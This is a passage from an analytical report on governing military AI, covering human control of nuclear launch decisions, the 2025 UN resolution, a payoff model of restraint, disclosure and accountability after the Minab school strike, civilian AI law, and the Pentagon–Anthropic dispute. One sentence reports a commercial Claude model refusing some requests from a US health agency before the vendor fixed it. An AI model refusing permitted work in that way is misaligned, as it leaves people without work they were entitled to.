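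A false alarm in September 1983 shows how much can depend on someone well below the leader. Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. The satellites did not use modern AI. But a rule that only a leader may order a launch would not have kept a human in Petrov's role, which was to decide what the leader's advisers heard.

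Switzerland thinks some of the warnings go too far. In the machine transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that the new nuclear resolution might wrongly imply that AI errors "could directly cause nuclear incidents". The delegate also thought the resolution confused ordinary digital faults with dangers specific to AI. A mistake would usually have to get past several people and other sensors before it led to a launch, but the danger is greater if those people all rely on the same software, because then they are not checking each other's work independently.

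AI outside nuclear command can also raise the risk of nuclear war, even if only humans can decide to launch. Pakistan warns in its letter that better surveillance could give a state false confidence that it can destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike. Pakistan also fears that automated conventional weapons could make a crisis between nuclear-armed neighbours harder to contain.

### What the 2025 resolution asked for

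Mexico introduced the UN General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded that people keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish policies stating that these systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons, and to explain how they would carry them out. It asked them to inform other states voluntarily, "without prejudice to national security". It also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

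The Assembly's request was modest because it did not ask states to keep AI out of nuclear command, accept inspections or meet a particular standard of human control. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the sponsors had given up much of their original ambition, and complained that the nuclear powers had still "elected to turn their back".

None of the nuclear-armed states voted for the text. Britain, France and the United States said jointly, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), that it did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They also repeated their commitment to human control, so they were not voting to let machines launch missiles.

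This is a weak reason for voting no. Japan also wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, but it only abstained. Switzerland wanted the text to explain how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and it still voted yes. The technical paragraph that bothered Switzerland got less support than the whole resolution, so some of the doubts were probably sincere. But RSIS suggests another motive for voting no, since even a non-binding resolution creates expectations about how nuclear powers should behave.

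The other nuclear powers gave different reasons. According to RSIS, Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the question among themselves before the Assembly took it up. The five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have held an official dialogue on nuclear risks since 2009, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025), it left out AI, which makes Russia's argument less persuasive. Pakistan abstained partly because the resolution ignored dangers outside command systems. It also argued that the text overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage their systems and what they disclose.

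On 3 November 2025, the United States delegate told the committee that the obstacle to nuclear disarmament was China's rapid build-up and Russia's new weapons, not "a shortage of conferences". The remark was about nuclear weapons in general, but it fits the American approach to AI, which sees the main danger as what a rival will do while others are talking.

### What Biden and Xi agreed, and what has happened since

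The most important agreement between rivals came a year earlier, on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also discussed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully. In May of that year, an American official, Paul Dean, had publicly asked China and Russia to promise that only people would decide to use nuclear weapons, as The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes* reported.

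This was a real concession to the American request, from a government that shares very little about its nuclear forces. But the two leaders did not define human control or create a way to check it. Their wording also covered only the decision itself, so software could do all the analysis behind an alarm as long as a person gave the order.

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists other promises that go further. The last column of the table is inferred from the wording.

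| State | Promise | Does it cover warning and analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes |
| Britain and France, 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions | Yes |
| Pakistan, 2024 | The same "informing and executing" language, in the Seoul summit's document | Yes |
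| China, 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" | Unclear |
| India, 2026 | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | Unclear |

The word "informing" matters because it covers people in Petrov's position. But it leaves open how much they must do, since an officer who glances at a screen and forwards the result is also involved in informing a decision. The association lists no comparable promise from Israel or North Korea.

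The Trump administration repeated its predecessor's promise in May 2026, in a report for that year's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it had reversed American votes on military AI in general. Congress had also made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

Progress between governments has been much slower. China said in a November 2025 white paper that people must bear "ultimate responsibility" and control all relevant weapons, but this adds little detail to what Xi had already accepted. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. According to HCSS's *Responsible by Design*, a commission that the Netherlands launched during the first REAIM summit has called for a legally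 binding agreement to keep humans in control of launch decisions, but the states that would have to sign it have so far refused to vote even for a recommendation.

### When does restraint pay?

Jin describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, as did the Dutch defence minister at the 2026 summit. In such a dilemma, two rivals would both be better off if both showed restraint, but each does better by automating, regardless of what the other does. A simple model, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements, shows when this description is right.

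Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to automate a military task. Let h be the expected harm from automating, such as accidents and escalation. Let g be a state's gain if only it automates, and v its loss if only its rival does. If both automate, their advantages cancel out and each is left with the harm.

| | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **You automate** | g − h | −h |
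| **You restrain** | 0 | −v |

Let q be the chance that your rival restrains. Automating is then worth qg − h on average, and restraint is worth −(1 − q)v. Assume that v is greater than g, because losing a war usually hurts more than winning one helps. Restraint is then the better choice only if

q > (v − h) / (v − g).

With v = 6 and g = 3, the answer depends heavily on h.

| Expected harm (h) | Value that q must exceed | Best choice |
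|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4/3 | Never restrain, because a probability cannot exceed 1 |
| 4 | 2/3 | Restrain if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so |
| 8 | −2/3 | Always restrain |

Only the first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side loses 2 when both automate and nothing when both restrain themselves, yet each does better by automating whatever its rival does. Trust doesn't solve this, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by automating. It would restrain itself only if automating carried some penalty.

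When h is 4, each side wants to do what the other does. Trust, or disclosure that raises q, can then make restraint stable. When h is 8, a government should hold back even if it is sure its rival won't. With these values of v and g, trust affects the choice only when h is between 3 and 6.

The model helps to explain why the same government can sound cautious about one use of AI and impatient about another. The United States, Britain and France promised human control of nuclear decisions in 2022 without waiting for China or Russia, as the model predicts for governments that think h is very high. American officials talk about most other military AI as if h were low. Lithuania's remark about irresponsible states expresses a worry about q. A country without a powerful rival has less to lose from restraint, so its v is small and it may support strict rules even if it agrees with Washington about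 how often the machines fail.

Among other things, the model leaves out degrees of automation. A government might accept software that sorts radar data but not software that recommends a launch. There are also usually more than two rivals, and they watch each other for years, so one side's restraint now can change q later. Nobody knows the value of h. For nuclear weapons, it would combine a tiny probability with an almost unlimited loss, and a small change in either estimate could reverse the model's result.

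The harm may also depend on what the rival does, because two fast systems reacting to each other could be more dangerous than one, as several governments fear. If this adds a harm of 1 when both sides automate, and h is 4, the value that q must exceed falls from two-thirds to one-half. Fear of escalation can therefore make restraint easier to justify, even between governments that don't trust each other much.

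The model also includes harm only as the deciding government sees it, so civilians in another country affect the result only as much as that government cares about them. Two rivals could both choose correctly by their own estimates and still make war more dangerous for people who had no say in either decision.

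## What are states willing to disclose, and who answers for mistakes?

In the middle case of the restraint model, a government will hold back only if its rival does too, so it has to find out what the rival is doing. Armies keep most of that secret, sometimes for good reasons.

Different audiences want different information about military AI. If a munition hits a truck, a foreign government may want to know whether the munition chose the truck by itself, while members of the attacking country's parliament may want to know who approved the weapon and how it performed in tests. The operator needs to know, in the seconds before the strike, why the software has marked the truck as a target. This last need is for explainability, and an army can meet it well without disclosing anything to parliament or foreign governments.

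### The inquiry into the Minab strike

The United States publishes its general rules on autonomous weapons, but those rules reveal little about any particular strike. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American forces hit a girls' school in Minab, the attack that critics have linked to old data in Maven. A preliminary military inquiry found that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites sources who later told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. These accounts do not establish what part Maven played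 in the strike.

Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. In July an official told CNN that the military needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes (CNN, carried by KEYT). More than two dozen senators demanded an unclassified account, and the Pentagon replied that "the investigation is ongoing" (Reuters, carried by Al-Monitor, 2026). President Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible.

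Without an official account, even the basic facts are in dispute. The senators' letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) cites reports of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. An Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) could not establish how many munitions hit the school, which it blamed on a lack of information from the Pentagon and on the Iranian government's use of the attack for political ends. By September some findings had apparently leaked. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike on Minab* (2026) cites officials involved in the inquiry as saying that the military knew within hours that it was responsible. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, so this needs independent confirmation.

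The silence in July was not unusual by itself. After an American aircraft killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, the Pentagon took almost seven months to release a redacted report. But it did release the report, and it announced that it had disciplined 16 people.

### What governments publish

The Department of Defense has cleared the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), for public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires the Pentagon to test a weapon again if machine learning or anything else changes how it operates. The weapon's interface must also be "readily understandable to trained operators".

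The Pentagon does not publish the results. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the directive's senior review. Either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need it, or officials had waived the requirement. In June 2026 DefenseScoop still described the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

Britain also publishes its rules but not its decisions. Its defence ministry issued an AI strategy and an accompanying policy in 2022, then more detailed instructions, JSP 936, in 2024. According to The Cove, a professional education site run by the Australian Army, JSP 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight", while the wider policy uses the phrase "meaningful human control". Outsiders can see and question this difference only because Britain published both documents.

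*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) compared four countries' principles for military AI. The United States, Britain and India had published similar principles, covering matters such as reliability and the ability to deactivate a system. China had not formalised any, although it had given the UN a position paper on safety and control. Russia outlined its armed forces' concept for AI weapons to the CCW's expert group in 2023.

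| Government | Published rules or principles | Published results for particular weapons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Approval process, testing standards and ethical principles | None; Congress receives some reports |
| Britain | Strategy, policy, detailed instructions and a description of its legal reviews | None |
| France | Strategy, and its defence ethics committee's 2021 opinion on autonomy in weapons | None |
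| China | Position papers and white papers, with few procedures | None |
| Russia | Diplomatic statements and the 2023 outline | None |

These governments therefore differ most in what they say about procedure. An American or British critic can point to a required step and ask whether officials took it, which is much harder in China or Russia. But officials may not follow even detailed rules, and a government that publishes little may still test its weapons carefully. According to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia has also resisted outside scrutiny of the diplomacy itself, as in the Geneva dispute over observers, including the European Union.

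Governments that promote responsible AI can also be slow to admit mistakes. In June 2015 a Dutch air strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government publicly accepted responsibility in November 2019, after the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC had reported on the attack. The strike didn't involve an autonomous weapon, so new technology can't explain the delay. Less than four years after accepting responsibility, the Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit.

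### What legislators learn

The congressional defense committees are entitled to more information than the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary must notify them within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and give the reasons. The secretary must also report to them every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 defense act also requires that they be notified of waivers. According to AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, each notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon or technology, and how long the waiver will last. Congress also now requires the annual report to cover legal reviews.

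The 30-day rule applies to the rewrite that Trump ordered in June 2026. If the Pentagon has changed the directive, it must explain the changes to the committees, even if it hasn't published the new text.

Like the Pentagon's approval process, these duties mostly concern weapons and can miss decision-support systems such as Maven. Lawmakers now want "some kind of governance around those too", Clark of the Hudson Institute says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* considers going further by treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The Pentagon would then have to review the software that proposes a target as well as the missile that hits it.

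U.S. lawmakers have also proposed better records of failures. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. The bill would require systems to keep the data and logic behind each choice of target. The House Armed Services Committee draft includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A separate Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would let operators report unreliable weapons without fear of reprisal.

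Near misses matter because they are more common than disasters and reveal many of the same faults. If software keeps marking farm vehicles as rocket launchers and operators keep correcting it, a good repository of incident reports would expose the fault before anyone died. Operators need to trust the reporting system to report such cases, so protection from reprisal is important.

### Why proof is hard even for a willing state

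Some weapons are fairly easy to inspect. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. This let each side check whether the other was keeping to the limits without revealing how to build or defeat the warheads.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms control agreements depend on monitoring that reveals enough for a rival to detect cheating, but not so much that it gives the rival a military advantage. If no arrangement meets both conditions, two governments may keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

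Suppose inspectors' access is rated from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). If a rival needs at least level 4 to catch serious cheating, and the inspected state can safely allow up to level 6, they can agree on any level from 4 to 6. But if the rival needs level 8 and the inspected state can safely allow only level 3, no inspection will satisfy both.

Autonomous weapons are closer to the second case because their autonomy is mostly in software. Inspectors could confirm that a drone waits for an operator's approval before each strike, but the army could later install different software or change one setting, and the drone would look the same. To rule this out, inspectors would need repeated access to the weapon and its records, perhaps in the middle of a war.

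Giving inspectors the code would not solve the problem either. Modern image-recognition software depends on millions of numbers learned from examples, and an inspector can't work out from reading them what the weapon will attack. But an enemy with a copy could test decoys and paint patterns against it until one fooled the sensor. Test flights would reveal less, but the host would choose which software to load for the day. A government that obeyed the rules might therefore refuse to prove it, and outsiders could not distinguish it from one that was cheating.

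Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An army would record the sensor data and the operator's commands for every strike and keep the recording secret. It would also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the recording, and give only the hash to an international body. If a strike later raised suspicion, the army could show investigators the recording, and they could check it against the hash.

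This is clever because the army reveals nothing about most of its strikes. It would also help resolve honest disputes, such as whether an operator approved a particular attack. But an army could leave its illegal strikes out of the system, and investigators would need other evidence that those strikes had happened. A recording also can't show whether the operator who pressed the button had thought about the target.

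### The voluntary measures on offer

States have some less intrusive options. China and Russia have not endorsed the American-led Political Declaration. The *Defense Primer*'s count of its endorsers dates from November 2024. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands among the endorsers of the 2026 REAIM document.

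| Measure | Status in 2026 | What it would reveal | A reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | 58 endorsements at the last count | Whatever each state thinks "appropriate" | Distrust of rules that Washington wrote |
| REAIM document | 45 endorsements | Policies and oversight arrangements | Fear that specific promises will limit a state but not its rivals |
| Exchanges on weapons reviews | Voluntary; REAIM covers methods | How lawyers assess a weapon, or its weaknesses if states share results | Enemies and victims' lawyers could use the results |
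| Notice of tests | In neither document | The time, place and perhaps type of weapon | It tells rivals where to look |
| Incident channels | REAIM suggests that states consider them | That a system has failed, and perhaps how | Admitting a weakness to an enemy |

Governments that endorse the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) promise to "release appropriate information" about how they implement it. Each government decides what is appropriate, so a short press release might be enough. The Declaration also calls for methods and data that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". That would help a military investigator work out why a weapon failed, but it doesn't give foreign governments any information. Under the Declaration, states should also make sure that self-learning systems haven't lost critical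 safety features, but they don't have to share the results.

REAIM (2026) recommends that states share information on policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review "where consistent with national security". An army can reasonably want some exception like this, but the government holding the information also decides whether the exception applies, and nobody else can check its reasons. The document also recommends audit trails, incident reporting and clear procedures for investigations, but only as national measures, with no duty to tell other states what an investigation found.

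Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, according to Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process. Jin Liang, the Beijing Daily reporter whose analysis Geopolitechs summarises, thinks the United States stayed out of the declaration partly to avoid "transparency constraints". He thinks China refused because it had doubts about vague principles and feared the framework would preserve the West's technological lead. A country that believes it is behind has another reason for secrecy, since disclosure would show its rival the size of the gap.

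The summit also did not adopt a proposal for a permanent forum for dialogue. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (Harjani and Liu, 2026) attributes this to the cost of running new international bodies. It also notes that nobody had announced a fourth summit, so it is unclear where endorsing states would exchange the information they have agreed to share.

Exchanges on weapons reviews could be the easiest measure to expand. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to review new weapons but not to publish the findings. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. States could start by sharing their methods, such as how many failed tests a reviewer would tolerate, without naming a weapon. That would help smaller countries set up their own reviews. It would not resolve China's doubt about whether such reviews are sufficient,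 because outsiders could not tell whether a review had ever stopped a weapon. Publishing full results would address that doubt, but a report that a munition confuses buses with radar vehicles in snow would be useful to an enemy.

Advance notice of tests works best for weapons that could start a war by accident. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, and the agreement has continued with Russia. An unannounced launch could look like an attack, and the other side would detect it anyway, so giving notice reveals little. A trial of new drone software usually looks like any other flight, and it may take place entirely in a simulator. Announcing it would help foreign spies more than it would reassure other states. Announcing a test of a thousand drones near a border might do more good than harm.

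Incident channels would be useful if a drone crossed that border by mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on rules for avoiding dangerous encounters at sea, with regular meetings to discuss violations. A similar arrangement for AI would let a government report quickly that a machine had malfunctioned and that no attack was under way. The other side might not believe the report, since a government could also claim a malfunction to excuse a real attack. It might also refuse to talk, as China did in February 2023 when it declined a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

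### Can a machine leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known accountability argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it. If a weapon learns and makes choices that people cannot predict, it seems unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for them, and the weapon itself cannot be guilty or suffer punishment. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Other writers call this absence of anyone to blame a "responsibility gap".

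Suppose a company trains a munition to recognise trucks that carry rocket launchers. A commander sends it to search a farming valley for half an hour, while an operator watches its video and can call it off. The software reports a 94% match, and the operator has six seconds to react. The munition hits a farmer's truck loaded with irrigation pipes and kills four people.

Everyone involved has an excuse. The developer warned the army that the software sometimes makes mistakes, but could not have predicted this one. The commander ordered attacks on rocket launchers, not farmers. The operator saw a high score and a blurred shape that looked right. If we look only at the moment of the strike, Sparrow seems correct.

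The usual reply is that all of them also made earlier choices, and that existing law already covers those choices.

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The company hid tests in which the software mistook pipes for rockets | The developer, for deceiving the army |
| The commander knew about the problem and still chose a farming valley | The commander |
| The operator saw children on the truck and let the attack continue | The operator |
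| Officials never had anyone test the software on farm vehicles | The state, and perhaps the officials |
| Everyone took reasonable care, and the pipes happened to look like rockets | Possibly nobody |

In the first four cases a person or institution did something wrong, and autonomy does not excuse it. Blame may be spread among several people, which is the "many hands problem" that Blanchard and Bruun describe, but a court or disciplinary board can still punish more than one of them.

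Convicting anyone of a crime is harder. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers "intentionally directing" attacks against civilians, and neither the commander nor the operator intended to attack civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and the United States, China and Russia don't belong to the court. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. But a munition cannot commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to charge the commander for his or her own conduct, such as knowingly sending an unreliable weapon into a populated valley.

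A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Additional Protocol I makes the parties to a conflict liable for violations by their armed forces, and their duty to take feasible precautions applies even when they don't intend to harm civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applies this argument to Minab, saying the outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The missing tests in the farming valley case could support the same conclusion, even if no official deserved prison.

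Getting a state to pay for a mistake can be difficult. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the American government and the companies that had built the ship's combat system. An American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, largely because American law bars lawsuits over combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. The ship had a human crew and a clear chain of command, so the families' difficulty had nothing to do with autonomy.

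Sparrow's argument is most convincing in the last row of the table. If everyone took reasonable care, many military lawyers would say that the attack broke no law, so the state would owe the family nothing. Soldiers also make honest mistakes that lead to no prosecutions, as at Kunduz. But after a human mistake, the family can at least ask the person who chose the target to explain that choice. After the strike in the valley, nobody could explain it, and the software's score of 94% explains little.

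This case may also become more common as weapons become less predictable. The Pentagon's 2012 list of possible causes of failure, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Commanders should answer for deciding to use a weapon where it is likely to meet such situations, even if they object that no one can be blamed for the unanticipated. This would settle who is responsible in many such cases, but it would also forbid many uses of weapons that learn or behave unpredictably.

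Developers have less power to prevent such mistakes than their technical knowledge suggests. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk and that Anthropic challenged this in court. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put any such model in an autonomous weapon. If an army did so after such a warning, the developer could fairly say that the army had accepted the risk.

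Trump's June 2026 memorandum shifts responsibility in the same direction. It bars companies from disabling models that the government has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). An army understandably wants software that a supplier can't switch off during a battle. But a developer who discovers that the software mistakes pipes for rockets would have to persuade the government to stop using it, and if the government refuses, it should answer for what happens.

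To decide between the rows of the table, an investigator would need the company's test results, any warnings that reached the commander, and the video that the operator saw, all of which the company or the army holds. In the United States, the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians might once have asked for this evidence, but Hegseth had "dramatically scaled back" the office before the Minab strike, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The Senate's draft bill would at least require American systems to record why they chose a target, though the farmer's family would still need the Pentagon's permission to see that record.

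## Do attitudes to civilian AI divide states along the same lines?

States mostly divide differently over civilian AI than over military AI. China regulates civilian AI closely but says very little about the AI its armed forces use. The United States has no general law on civilian AI, yet it has published a more detailed approval process for autonomous weapons than China or Russia. The European Union has the most ambitious civilian law, but that law exempts armed forces, and EU members disagree about weapons.

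### Civilian rules in late 2026

The EU's 2024 AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few and sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit and helping police assess evidence. China has binding rules on personal data, recommendation algorithms, chatbots and facial recognition, but no single AI law. In the United States, the White House instructs federal agencies on how to use AI, and states such as California pass their own laws.

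| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions machines may not make alone | People can generally refuse fully automated decisions with serious effects; high-risk systems will need human oversight | People can refuse fully automated decisions with major effects; AI may assist judges but not decide cases | No general federal rule; civilian agencies must keep human oversight of "high-impact" uses |
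| Disclosure | Developers must document general-purpose models and summarise their training data | Companies must register influential algorithms with the state and label AI-generated content | Federal agencies list many of their uses of AI; California makes the largest developers publish safety plans |
| Police and surveillance | Ban on most live facial recognition by police in public, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats | Limits on facial recognition by companies; wide permission for public security | No national ban; some cities and states restrict police facial recognition |

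Some of the rules in the European column have not taken effect yet. In 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus regulation. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October, the rules for high-risk uses such as policing and hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard.

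Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes to the EU AI Act "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so the criticism is that the EU relaxed it too little. The amendment also made the Act stricter in places, adding restrictions on intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the ALFIE research project.

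The delay to the high-risk rules postpones a safeguard on police use of facial recognition until December 2027. If software matches a face in a crowd to a wanted person, the Act will normally require two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. This is more specific than anything the experts' draft on autonomous weapons requires of an operator, but lawmakers can waive it for police if they consider it disproportionate. The ban on most live facial recognition has applied since February 2025.

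Chinese and European rights to refuse an automated decision look similar as written, but the two differ much more over the state's own use of AI. China's 2025 rules on facial recognition require shops and landlords to offer people another way to prove who they are, but allow cameras in public places when they are needed for public security. Chinese companies must also tell regulators more about their algorithms than the public sees. China's rules are strict mainly towards companies, while the EU also restricts its members' police. Calling both "pro-regulation" hides this difference, which matters more for armies because they are also part of the state.

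### Where the civilian rules stop

The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company built them. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to farmers and to an army, the Act still applies to the civilian version. The exclusion is weak evidence of what Europeans think of autonomous weapons, because defence is mostly a matter for the EU's member states. The European Parliament called for a ban on such weapons in 2018.

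China draws a similar boundary. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services that companies offer to the public, so they don't apply to software made only for the armed forces. Its data security law leaves military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

International agreements also separate civilian from military AI, and some governments accept much more regulation of civilian AI. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature. Britain, Israel and the United States signed, although all three have resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. The treaty was easier to accept because it leaves out national defence and gives governments a lot of freedom over how they deal with private companies. It doesn't bind a signatory until that country ratifies it, and the United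 States signed under the Biden administration.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue between governments, and limited both to non-military matters. The panel's work could still be useful to armies. For example, a finding that language models give unreliable answers under pressure would matter for military uses as well as for hospitals. But the panel has no mandate to recommend how armies should respond.

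In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and Russia voted in favour. Two months earlier Russia had joined the United States in opposing even informal talks on military AI. American distrust of the UN's role therefore extends to civilian AI, while Russia's objections are narrower.

### Two declarations in one month

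On 21 February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. China and the United States were among them, although neither had endorsed the REAIM document in A Coruña earlier that month.

Neither text was binding, so their content explains the difference better than their legal force does. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments. It called for secure and trustworthy AI, energy-efficient systems and benefits "shared by humanity", and it described voluntary projects such as pooling research capacity. A government could sign it without changing anything, whereas the REAIM document made practical recommendations, such as audit trails, that parliaments and allies could ask about.

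The United States and China could also both find something they liked in the New Delhi declaration. It recognised "industry-led voluntary measures", which suits an American administration that dislikes regulation, and its language about sharing benefits suits China, which complains about rivals trying to dominate the technology. The United States doesn't sign such texts automatically, and had refused to endorse the previous year's summit statement. However, part of the gap may come from each government's relations with the summit hosts, India and Spain.

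The subject also mattered. Two rivals developing better translation software can each gain from the other's work, but a rival that learns how an army tests its drones gains at that army's expense.

### How civilian limits reach the armed forces

Armies buy much of their AI from companies whose main customers are civilians, so armies can face limits even where civilian law doesn't apply to them. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a government that imposes few rules on companies gets better technology sooner, but the companies may refuse to build what it wants or may let rivals get the technology. If the government imposes strict rules or builds systems itself, it gains control but loses some of the companies' expertise. Johansen and Kruck expect governments to keep changing their approach because no option satisfies them for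 long. Fast technical progress encourages governments to loosen control, while rivalry with other powers encourages them to tighten it.

A supplier can build limits into its product. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control, an American public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The same version might also refuse to discuss explosives with an army that bought it.

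A supplier can also write limits into a contract, but they only work if the customer follows them. Civilian law has a weaker, indirect effect. Mistral must follow the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models when it sells to civilians, so French forces that use the same models benefit from documentation that the Act does not require for them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-known conflict over a supplier's limits began in autumn 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon then asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, against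 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On weapons, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued mainly that Claude was not yet reliable enough. On surveillance, the company argued that existing laws predate what AI has made possible. For example, agencies can lawfully buy location records from data brokers, and AI makes it easy to combine them into a profile of almost anyone. A contract that allows every lawful use would also allow this profiling.

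The Pentagon mainly argued that vendors should not control its decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Thayer (2026) makes the same argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. Thayer says the military faces uncertainty if a vendor it depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its product.

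Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, gave two examples. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. A commander can't wait for a company to answer the phone during an attack. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. But the court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

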